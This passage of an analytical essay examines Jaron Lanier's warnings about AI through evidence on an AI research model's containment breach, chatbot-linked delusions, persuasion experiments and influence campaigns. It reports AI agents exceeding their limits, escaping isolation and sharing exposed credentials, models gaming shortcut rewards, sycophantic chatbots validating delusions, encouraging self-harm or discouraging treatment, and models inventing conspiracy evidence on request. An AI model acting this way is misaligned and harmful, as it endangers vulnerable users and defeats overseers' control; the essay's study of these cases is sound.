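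OpenAI has reasons to favour particular explanations. It calls the attack a "warning shot" for the world, which makes it sound like the start of a general trend, but in its technical report it also calls the attack an "outlier scenario" caused by a rare combination of events, which makes the company look less careless. The outside investigators could not determine which explanation was right. METR took no payment, though it accepted computing credits, and it stands by its findings. But OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, and the investigators could not run the research model themselves and had to rely on other, often unreliable, AI agents to read most of the transcripts. Their investigation did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

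All the agents faced the same weak containment and the same faulty problem set, yet the research model drove the attack. This difference is some evidence that bad test design wasn't the whole explanation. But the research model had also gone through training while an earlier message board was in use, so it had an unusual chance to learn the trick. A fair comparison would give several models the same problems, instructions and amount of time.

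OpenAI has instead tried changing the instructions and software around the model. In preliminary experiments after the attack, it found that the setup it uses in its products could reduce a model's tendency to break into systems on these tests more than a hundredfold. This favours the human-failure reading, since the company could have provided clear limits from the start. But it also means that the model's good conduct depended on that setup. If a hundredfold reduction had applied to the 700 agents that joined the attack, seven would have remained, and a single agent found the exposed credentials and shared them with all the others.

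The most informative experiment would repeat the training without rewarding the shortcuts. If the new model stayed within its limits even on impossible problems, the rewards probably caused the original behavior. If it still exceeded its limits, investigators would have to look at the problems, the instructions or the original training text. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigators to ask related questions after such incidents, including whether they can trace the misconduct to particular training runs and whether the developer's remedies would address its causes.

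Developers can also learn from failed attempts. Better isolation will prevent harm whichever explanation is right, but the logs should differ depending on the cause. If impossible problems and vague instructions caused the behaviour, agents given solvable problems and clear limits should stop looking for ways around the isolation. If training has made it a habit, they will keep trying even when they never succeed.

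## Do chatbots cause delusion and dependence?

When Lanier warns of insanity, he means a society that no longer agrees on basic facts. But doctors have begun to describe patients whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, so researchers can test part of his forecast by studying individuals. They have good evidence that a flattering chatbot can make people more confident when they are wrong, but much weaker evidence that a chatbot can make a healthy person psychotic.

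### What "AI psychosis" means

Psychosis is a syndrome that seriously distorts a person's sense of reality, mainly through delusions or hallucinations. A delusion is a fixed belief that does not change despite evidence against it. "AI psychosis" is the press's name for cases in which such symptoms appear or get worse while someone is using a chatbot heavily. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models, notes that this is not an established diagnosis. The press accounts mostly describe delusions and lost sleep without hallucinations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) prefers the broader term "AI delusions" because delusions and psychosis vary so much from person to person, and because the term names a symptom without implying a diagnosis.

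People's delusions have long involved the technology of their day. A classic 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" acted on them through invisible wires. Unlike that imagined machine, a chatbot can answer the person, and it tends to agree with them.

Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and confident false statements. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* describes the usual course of the reported cases. Someone starts with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions, and then the user and the chatbot begin to build on each other's statements. Psychiatrists compare this to *folie à deux*, a rare condition in which one person passes a delusion to another. Here the user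 supplies the belief, and the chatbot returns it in a more elaborate form that the user takes as confirmation.

An example with made-up numbers shows how far a chatbot's agreement could mislead even a careful reasoner. A man thinks there is a 5 percent chance that he has made a great discovery. He asks a chatbot repeatedly, and it agrees each time. He treats each agreement as he would an honest colleague's, as 1.5 times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. By the usual rule for updating on evidence, each agreement multiplies his odds by 1.5, so he is 29 percent confident after five agreements and 75 percent confident after ten. But if the chatbot would have agreed whether or not the idea was true, its agreement is not evidence, and he should still be at 5 percent. He wrongly assumed that the chatbot would sometimes disagree, and he treated its repeated answers as independent evidence.

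### One conversation, step by step

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s with no psychiatric history who came to an emergency department after about a week of strange behaviour. He had taken psilocybin mushrooms, ketamine, cocaine and alcohol at an event, then slept about five hours over six nights while talking at length with ChatGPT (GPT-4o). He later gave Shah and Morrin, both psychiatrists, a transcript.

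He began by asking about magic mushrooms. ChatGPT's replies focused on the benefits, with a brief warning about the risks and advice on how often to take them. He then described extraordinary insights and asked whether he had "completed life". ChatGPT answered that he had completed "Level 1 of Enlightenment". When he asked whether he had created a parallel universe, ChatGPT described this as a change in his perception, but added that he might be "at the frontier of human consciousness". That reply kept the grandeur of his claim, which was the part that mattered to his illness. Other replies included advice on promoting and branding his revelations.

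Near the end, probably when he was already in hospital, he asked what mania was. ChatGPT replied that people with mania usually lose insight, whereas he was "checking in, wanting care", thus using his question as evidence against the diagnosis. Doctors prescribed the antipsychotic olanzapine, which he declined, partly because of the chatbot's advice. They detained him under mental health law and wrote "no ChatGPT" into his care plan. He improved over the following weeks, but he had also stopped using drugs, started sleeping and taken olanzapine for part of that time, so his recovery does not show whether the ban helped.

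ChatGPT gave him some sensible advice, telling him to sleep, not to leave his job without a plan, and not to release an unedited two-hour recording of his thoughts. Shah and Morrin think the drugs are the more likely cause of the episode and call the chatbot's contribution speculative. But the man said the chatbot influenced his decision to refuse treatment, and a chatbot that keeps a sick person from treatment does harm even if it did not contribute to the illness.

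### Case reports, chat logs and health records

A single case can show that something happens, but it rarely shows why. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who had delusions of grandeur and hallucinated voices. Her parents found thousands of messages she had exchanged with a chatbot over the previous three months, and some of its replies suggested that she had supernatural powers. The conversations came before the crisis, so they could have helped cause it. But she also had a fever, a racing heart and bouts of confusion, which can point to a physical illness.

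Moore and colleagues analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or whose families said so. Software sorted the messages into 28 categories, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. They classed 15.5 percent of the users' messages as delusional. About half of the users had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as ways to travel faster than light. The chatbot said the user or the user's ideas had grand significance in 37.5 percent of its messages.

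The researchers read every message that the software had marked as suicidal and confirmed that 69 of them were. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of these cases, and encouraged or assisted self-harm in about 10 percent. One user died by suicide while messaging.

These figures come from people for whom something had already gone wrong, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The figures therefore can't be used to work out how often chatbot use ends badly, or whether people who came to no harm received the same flattery. Some of the counts are also uncertain, because the software agreed with the human majority 78 percent of the time and the paper gives both 15 and 19 as the number of users who expressed romantic interest in the chatbot.

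The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard suggested in August 2023 that chatbots might strengthen delusions in vulnerable people (Augustin 2025, *KI-assoziierte Psychose*). This was five months after Lanier's Guardian interview and before most of the known cases. His group later searched for mentions of chatbots in the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, who had not volunteered to take part. Futurism reports that they found 181 notes, and Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have harmed 38 patients. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, the main problem was worsened delusions, with some possible cases of worsened mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders.

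The figure of 38 is probably too low, because the search could find only what staff had written down. Østergaard calls it the tip of the iceberg, but he also says in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* that part of the increase probably reflects greater awareness among staff. The larger problem is that the search did not compare patients who used chatbots with similar patients who did not.

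Without that comparison, coincidence could account for many cases. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites surveys in which roughly 25 to 50 percent of people used chatbots for their mental health. If 1,000 people were going to become psychotic this year with or without chatbots, then at that rate between 250 and 500 of them would talk to a chatbot about their mental health. Some of those conversations would look alarming, because people who are becoming ill tell their chatbots about it.

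Illness may also drive people to chatbots. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* notes that compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people may all come before a marked breakdown. A person in early mania is awake at four in the morning and eager to talk, when only a chatbot may be available. In that case, the illness would have caused the heavy use, although the chatbot could still make the illness worse. To separate these two effects, researchers would need to follow a large group from before anyone became ill, or see whether psychiatric admissions fall after a company makes a popular model less agreeable.

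### More than half a million people a week

OpenAI can see far more conversations than any hospital. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that, among users active in a given week, 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Some users were in more than one group.

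ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society. Taking 0.07% of 800 million gives 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania, and the same calculation for suicidal planning gives 1.2 million. The 560,000 is a weekly figure, and many of the same people may be counted again the next week, so it can't be multiplied by 52 to get a yearly total.

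The 560,000 figure is also a count of people whom software flagged, and OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose, for example, that 80,000 of the 800 million really were psychotic or manic, and that the software caught 90 percent of them and wrongly flagged 0.061 percent of everyone else. It would flag 72,000 people correctly and 488,000 incorrectly, for the same total of 560,000. OpenAI has not published the error rates that would show how close this example is to the truth.

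Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill. Any group of 800 million people includes many with psychosis, and some of them would be ill even if chatbots did not exist. The count would suggest that ChatGPT was a cause only if the rate among its users were higher than among similar people who don't use chatbots, and OpenAI made no such comparison. Shah and Morrin still cited the estimate in June 2026, but cautioned that it had not been peer reviewed.

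The figure is more useful as a measure of OpenAI's responsibility, because the way ChatGPT responds to these people may affect how they fare, whatever brought them to it. OpenAI says that an update to GPT-5 reduced unsatisfactory responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65 percent. The company measured this against its own standard, but outside clinicians who compared answers in such conversations also found 39 percent fewer undesirable responses from the new model than from GPT-4o.

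### Experiments on flattery

Researchers can't ethically try to make volunteers delusional, but they can study a milder version of the same process. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how much chatbots flatter. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and found that the models endorsed what the user had done 49 percent more often than people did. They also gave the models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had decided that the writer was in the wrong in every one of these posts, but the models took the writer's side in 51 percent of them.

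The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had randomly assigned each person a model that endorsed the user's actions or one that did not. Those with the flattering model rated themselves about one point higher on a seven-point scale of being in the right, and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the two experiments where participants imagined themselves in someone else's quarrel.

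Participants were randomly assigned to models, so these differences are evidence of causation, which the case reports and OpenAI's estimates cannot provide. In 2023, Lanier had hoped that people who have to ask a chatbot for something would be more discerning than people scrolling through a feed. These participants asked about matters they knew at first hand, but flattery still swayed them.

However, the experiments measured only feelings and intentions right after a short conversation, and overconfidence in a quarrel is very different from psychosis. They also had no neutral group, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. Part of the one-point gap may therefore come from criticism lowering people's opinion of themselves rather than from flattery.

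Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 percent more willing to return to the model that wrote them. This gives companies a reason to keep a harmful feature. In late April 2025, OpenAI had already had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o within days of its release because it praised users too lavishly. OpenAI explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. The company did not intend this result, which makes it a small, well-documented case of the misalignment that Russell describes, and it produced the kind of behaviour that Lanier fears.

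The withdrawal did not end the flattery. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, 81 percent of the conversations were with versions of GPT-4o, but the flattery continued in the conversations with GPT-5.

### Loneliness and dependence

Dependence is easier to study than delusion, because volunteers can safely use a chatbot for a month. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each participant to type, talk to a neutral voice or talk to an emotionally expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they liked. The team came from MIT and OpenAI, so OpenAI was helping to test its own product, but they registered their questions in advance, according to a companion paper, *Investigating Affective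 Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025).

By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely, but they also spent slightly less time with other people. These changes are weak evidence of ChatGPT's effects, because every participant used it and there was no group without a chatbot for comparison. A holiday or a change in the weather could have had the same effect.

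The comparisons between the assigned groups are more reliable, and the differences are small. After adjusting for time spent, people who used the expressive voice scored about 0.11 points lower on a five-point scale of emotional dependence than people who typed. Those who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier but slightly less dependent than those who chose their own topics.

In the most worrying result, people who spent more time with the chatbot each day finished the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for how they had started. But participants chose how long to talk, so someone whose relationship broke down in the second week might have become lonelier and talked to ChatGPT more for that reason. Average use was only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people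 who spend whole nights talking to a chatbot.

Chatbots can also help. Moore and colleagues cite a randomized trial of a therapy chatbot among American adults with depression, anxiety or eating disorders, in which symptoms fell significantly more among users than among people on a waiting list. This is stronger evidence of benefit than any case report is of harm. However, people on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from the hope and attention that any treatment brings. The result also may not apply to general assistants or paid companions, which differ from a chatbot built for therapy.

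Both findings may be right, but for different people. An anxious user may benefit from a chatbot's repeated reassurance, while a manic user needs somebody to contradict him.

### The lawsuits

Bereaved families and former users have sued chatbot companies. One early case followed the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who had used Character.AI, a service that lets people talk with invented characters. Another concerned Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT. In November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project filed seven more lawsuits against OpenAI, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide.

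No one disputes that the two boys died or that they had used chatbots, but the claim that chatbots caused their deaths is an allegation. So is the claim, reported by the Australian Psychological Society in October 2025, that ChatGPT guided an American high-school student to take his own life. Neither a complaint nor a settlement proves an allegation. In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general sent chatbot developers a letter demanding safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs", but the letter is not a finding of fault.

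OpenAI announced more referrals to crisis lines and human review where a user seems at risk of physical harm. Character.AI announced an end to open-ended role play for users under 18. The companies may have acted because they thought their products were dangerous, or because they expected more lawsuits.

A verdict on whether a product contributed to one person's death would be little evidence of how often such products harm people. But lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records that researchers cannot get by asking, and those records might show what the company knew about flattery and when.

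### Does it matter whether users think the chatbot is a being?

Many people worry about flattering chatbots, but Lanier makes the more specific claim that treating the software as a creature is what puts people at risk. The chat logs in Moore and colleagues' study give this claim some support. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person of some kind, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot implied that it had feelings or was conscious. One man concluded that AI was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide against it, and that he had to kill the company's employees. He could hardly have reached that conclusion while thinking of ChatGPT as a collaboration among writers. Another participant began by writing fiction with a chatbot and came to believe it was a living version of one of the characters.

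The belief also went with longer conversations. When a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot became about four times as likely to claim or imply sentience within its next three messages, and conversations lasted longer after such claims. But the belief could be a symptom of delusion as easily as a cause, and a person who is already absorbed will talk for longer and see more in the replies. In Fang and colleagues' trial, participants who saw ChatGPT as a friend were slightly more dependent on it and less sociable, but they gave their opinion of it only at the end, when dependence might already have shaped that opinion.

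Lanier's claim did less well in experiments that controlled how human the chatbot seemed. Fang and colleagues found that the expressive voice left people a little less dependent than plain text. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave participants the same flattery in either a warm, human tone or a machine-like one. In another, they told participants that either a person or an AI system had written the reply. Neither change detectably affected how far flattery swayed participants' judgement, though they trusted the reply less when they thought it came from AI.

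Cheng and colleagues found that flattery had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. This fits another remark Lanier made to UnHerd, that people come to harm when they believe too much in the intelligence of software. He usually treats that belief and the belief that AI is a new creature as one mistake, but a person can hold one without the other. Shah and Morrin's patient said he had come to see AI as a source he could trust because he had used it reliably at home and at work for years. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as the pooled knowledge of millions of writers might trust it more for that reason. The man in the arithmetic above needed to know only that the chatbot would have agreed with anybody.

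Cheng and colleagues' volunteers were ordinary adults thinking about ordinary quarrels, so tone may still matter a great deal to a lonely person after six months with an AI lover. A trial could test this by teaching a random selection of a companion chatbot's new users to see it as Lanier does, then comparing their dependence with other users' a few months later. Moore and colleagues recommend that general-purpose chatbots stop claiming to be sentient and stop expressing love for their users. Developers could make these changes without waiting for the trial, because the changes would protect users whatever they believe about AI.

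## Does AI persuasion damage shared understanding?

Lanier's larger fear is that people will use AI on one another until they can no longer understand each other. For that to happen, AI must be able to change minds, someone must use it to persuade a large public, and that public must come to agree less about what is real. The evidence gets weaker at each step. Experiments show that AI can persuade, and investigators have caught governments trying to exploit this, but there is little sign so far that these attempts have changed what whole societies believe.

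### How far a conversation can move people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, in which 76,977 British adults discussed politics with one of 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, talked for up to ten turns with a model that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. On average across versions of the experiment, they moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than people who had no such conversation. When the researchers contacted some of them again after a month, about 40 percent of the effect remained.

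The team also studied what makes a model persuasive. Ten times as much computing power in training added only about 1.6 points, while two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Giving the models information about each participant added less than half a point, though many people expect AI to persuade by tailoring its message to each person. Telling a model to concentrate on facts and evidence worked much better, moving people 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can".

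Across all the experiments, 81 percent of the models' claims were broadly accurate, but the changes that made a model more persuasive tended to make it less accurate. When told to concentrate on information, the newer version of GPT-4o was accurate in 62 percent of its claims, compared with 78 percent otherwise. The researchers estimated that a model set up for maximum persuasion would move people 15.9 points and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up evidence, it made more false claims but persuaded people no better. Accuracy may fall because a model pushed to make many claims runs out of accurate ones.

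*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants. The human persuaders included professional canvassers and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned for a second round after practising against the AI that had beaten them.

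| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points) |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Best performers in an online tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

The AI won largely because it was fast. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to the debaters' length and pace, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and did no better than the coached debaters. Participants were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

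The AI also beat canvassers at raising money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity. But when the team surveyed participants again five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too.

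In all these experiments people decided what the AI argued for, so the results fit Lanier's account of people using software on one another. His description of a model as a mash-up also fits a program that persuades by quickly producing what other people have written. The results give less support to his view that people must first believe too much in the software's intelligence. Hackenburg and colleagues note that studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive.

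### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are a better test of Lanier's fear than policy disputes, because people can disagree about policy and still agree on the facts, while most conspiracy theories make false claims about what happened. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it.

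Earlier studies had found that such conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, and this one found the same. In the first experiment, belief fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot argued against the theory, but rose by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, but the ordinary version promoted the theories almost as readily and about as effectively. One participant was 49 percent confident that the government was spraying "chemtrails" from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After the ordinary GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99 percent. A second conversation, which corrected the false claims, lowered it to 10 percent.

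Such corrections generally left people believing the theory less than at the start. But the corrections came immediately, so they show little about someone who hears only the false version for a year. Arguing for the truth also produced large shifts in belief more often. In the first experiment, 16 percent of people moved by at least 40 points when the chatbot argued against the theory, compared with 7 percent when it argued in favour.

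Costello and colleagues also told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by only 4.6 points, partly because it sometimes argued against the theory. Its ability to reduce belief hardly changed. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, which a fact-checker who checked each claim separately might not catch.

Developers' choices made a large difference. In the last experiment, the researchers told four newer models to promote the theories and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 usually complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories, and belief fell by 14 points.

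In that experiment, people were also more careful about what they would say in public. Participants wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation and rated how likely they would be to share it. When the chatbot argued against the theory, the proportion willing to share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When Claude, Gemini or Grok argued for the theory, that proportion rose by only 4 to 9 points, which could have been chance. This is encouraging, because a false belief does less damage to a shared picture of the world when people keep it to themselves. But the posts were never published, and everyone in the study had started out unsure, so committed believers may be much more willing to share.

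People who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, which partly supports Lanier's remark about believing too much in software. But people who used AI often were harder to persuade, so familiarity may offer some protection.

### Covert campaigns

Much of the public evidence about covert campaigns comes from OpenAI, which bans propagandists it catches using ChatGPT and publishes reports on them. These reports cover only OpenAI's own customers. In the 2025 persuasion study, extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o, so a competent propagandist may not need ChatGPT.

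In May 2024, OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert operations in three months, and that the operations were "still struggling to reach and engage authentic audiences", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI disrupts threat actors that were using its AI models*. Ben Nimmo, who leads the company's investigations, told Michigan Public (2024) that AI can produce content but doesn't put it in front of people in a credible way. Some operators tried to fake an audience. KIOS's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025) describes a Chinese operation that used ChatGPT to write posts, replies to those posts, and a performance review of its own work.

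A Russian campaign from early 2026 shows how much distribution matters. An operator asked ChatGPT for seven tweets in a single prompt, and six accounts posted them. The most popular tweet got more than 150,000 views and the least popular got 57. Dagens' *ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian network used to fuel covert influence campaign* reports that the account with the largest reach had over 600,000 followers and the smallest 827. The same model wrote all seven tweets, so the difference in views probably came mostly from the accounts.

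Researchers rate such campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one, for activity that stays on one platform, to six. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* rated a campaign from China that falsely claimed ChatGPT users' data had been compromised as a one. A Russian campaign built around a supposed research institute reached the low end of level three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*.

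In October 2026, OpenAI reported the first influence operation it had rated a five. A Russian group had set up a fake think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation, and politicians in several countries had probably commented publicly as a result, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. In the same report, OpenAI described an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in real outlets. OpenAI rated those articles a four but the operation's social media comments only a two, according to Qazinform's *OpenAI disrupts Russian, Iranian AI-enabled influence operations*.

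These campaigns reached further than earlier ones, but AI may not have been the reason. The think tank's local employees, who didn't know they were working for Russians, wrote most of its original material. The group used ChatGPT mainly for internal reports, according to Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda*. It also asked ChatGPT to find incidents the group could take credit for, so the group's reports are poor evidence of what it achieved. Both operations gained credibility from real institutions, which propagandists could do long before ChatGPT.

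### The warning about AI swarms

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect the next campaigns to differ by using "swarms" of AI-controlled accounts. These accounts would keep the same identities over time, remember past conversations, coordinate while varying their tone, and adjust to people's reactions with little human help. *Science* published the warning in 2026.

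Deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images, have already appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Russian network has also copied articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training text. Other harms are still a forecast. One operator could use a swarm of AI accounts to make a fringe opinion look popular in many communities at once, or to give each community a different false story. Readers might then mistake the operator's accounts for neighbours who agree with each other.

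This comes closest to what Lanier fears. The attack on Hugging Face showed that hundreds of agents can coordinate without a person directing them, but those agents were exchanging technical findings and did not have to win strangers' trust. Schroeder and colleagues also cite Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign as a reason for caution, since 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the material and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm would be cheaper and more flexible, but it would still have to reach people who were not already looking for its messages.

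### The sceptics and two elections

Simon, Altay and Mercier had already argued in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that fears about AI and misinformation were overblown. False stories were plentiful and easy to find before AI, but most people do not look for them, so a larger supply gains few new readers. Better quality may not help much either, because a polished fake can look less authentic than a crude one. Personalized messages still have to reach the right people, and AI does not provide a way to do that. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the argument, *Fears about the impact of generative AI on misinformation are overblown*, most recipients also give such messages little attention.

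Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, reviewed the evidence from the 2024 elections and concluded that the large effects of AI many had predicted did not happen, and that traditional sources of influence mattered far more.

Spending on AI-generated political advertisements in the United States rose from about $50,000 in 2024 to more than $187 million in the November 2026 midterms, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway*. One advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democrat who went on to win his Senate race in Michigan, laughing at cards that read "Celebrate 9/11". KPBS's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026) reports that more than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans, many of whom lost. Strategists thought the advertisements were often too absurd to persuade anyone.

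The sceptics can fairly count this as a second success, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Polls had predicted a Democratic victory, and the Republicans might have lost by more without the advertisements. To measure the advertisements' effect, researchers would have to compare voters who saw them with similar voters who did not.

The argument about inattention is also less convincing for chatbots than for advertisements, because people who ask a question usually read the answer. *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cites a survey by an American political consultants' foundation in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race. Twice as many had already received election information in an AI search summary. A popular chatbot already has an audience, so the company that runs it could influence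 voters more easily than any foreign propagandist.

In *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, Ahmed (2026) reports that popular chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories in tests by the Brennan Center, where he works. But most could not recognize AI-generated images, audio or video, even content they had made themselves. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a video is real may therefore get a wrong answer.

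### Persuasion and division

An election result would not settle Lanier's claim, because a country can lose its shared understanding of reality whichever party wins. The persuasion experiments don't settle it either, because they measure how much people's views change but not whether those views grow further apart.

Suppose one group is 40 percent confident that a vaccine is safe, another is 60 percent confident, and each talks to a chatbot that pushes it further from the other. If both shift by 12.9 points, as people did in the 2026 study, the gap grows from 20 points to nearly 46. If only 1.9 points of each shift remain months later, the gap is about 24. But if one chatbot moves both groups equally in the same direction, the gap stays at 20. Whether persuasive AI divides people depends on whether different groups hear different arguments, and on how often they hear them. The 2026 study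 did not test the effect of having such conversations every day.

If most people rely on a few similar chatbots, they might come to agree too much. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies could gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. People who share the opinions a company chose for them have been manipulated, but they can still understand one another, so Lanier's concern about mutual unintelligibility does not cover this danger.

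AI could also damage shared understanding without persuading anyone. If people know that any video might be fake, they can dismiss a real one that embarrasses their side. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some propagandists may want to be caught, since exposure also spreads doubt. Several experts told CNA that the real harm of the midterm campaigns may have been deeper division and distrust. That is plausible, but it is the experts' judgement rather than a measured result. Researchers could test it by showing people genuine and fake clips every year and recording how often they reject the genuine ones.

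### Lanier's hope for remixing

Lanier also thinks the same technology could bring people together. He told UnHerd that two friends who had written differing essays could ask a program to "mash them up 12 different ways". Reading the results might help them notice ways to reconcile their views that neither had seen. He compared this to a therapist who suggests trying different words, and admitted there was "no guarantee it'll help".

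The conspiracy experiments give him some indirect support, because they show that a conversation with a machine can change people's minds on subjects where argument often seems hopeless. But those chatbots argued for one side, which a remix doesn't do. Reading twelve essays is also more like reading a written message than having a conversation, and in the 2025 study a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a written message. Persuasion may be the wrong measure, though, and a better test would be whether each friend could afterwards describe the other's view in a way the other accepted.

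Remixing would probably work best when people disagree about priorities. If one friend wants new housing because rents are high and another wants to protect a park, a remix might suggest building on a car park. It would help much less if two neighbours disagreed about whether an epidemic had started, because a compromise between a true account and a false one is still partly false.

A model could slant a remix by leaving things out, just as GPT-4o misled people with true statements. The two friends would at least be well placed to notice, since each wrote one of the originals.

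## Does treating AI as a being weaken human responsibility?

Lanier thinks a person must always answer for the harm a chatbot does, such as misleading a voter or encouraging a delusion. He fears that people who see AI as a being will stop holding its makers to account. He objects to agency framing, which means describing an AI system as a being with its own aims rather than as a tool or a human product. Many safety researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the same description, because a system that might act unexpectedly needs more supervision than one that only does what its user tells it.

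### The debate with Ben Goertzel

In January 2026, Lanier debated Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long worked towards artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most mental tasks), on a podcast. "I don't care how autonomous your AI is," Lanier said, arguing that some human has to be responsible for what it does (Salmon, 2026, *Goertzel & Lanier clash over AI autonomy & control*). He argued that law and society depend on people being real, and that anyone who assigns responsibility to technology will "undo civilisation".

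Goertzel replied that it is "stupid" to privilege our own species morally over other complex self-organising systems. He said societies choose whether to recognise an AI as autonomous, and thought they could grant that recognition without undoing civilisation if they wrote the new rules wisely. He also wants developers to teach AI systems why harm matters, as well as block harmful behaviour, and to spread control among many participants. In another debate, Shapira's *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he argues for speeding up such decentralised development. He has a stake in decentralised AI because he runs SingularityNET, which belongs to the alliance that promotes it and produced the podcast.

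The two men were partly answering different questions. Goertzel was mostly asking how people should regard future machines, while Lanier was asking who should answer for what a machine does. A future AI could deserve respect while the company that released it still had to pay for the damage it caused. But Goertzel's plan creates a practical problem, because a victim may have nobody to sue if thousands of strangers each run part of a system and none of them can switch it off. TechRadar's *Society cannot function if no one is accountable for AI* agrees with Lanier on accountability but suggests that decentralised AI might prove safer, without explaining who would answer for it.

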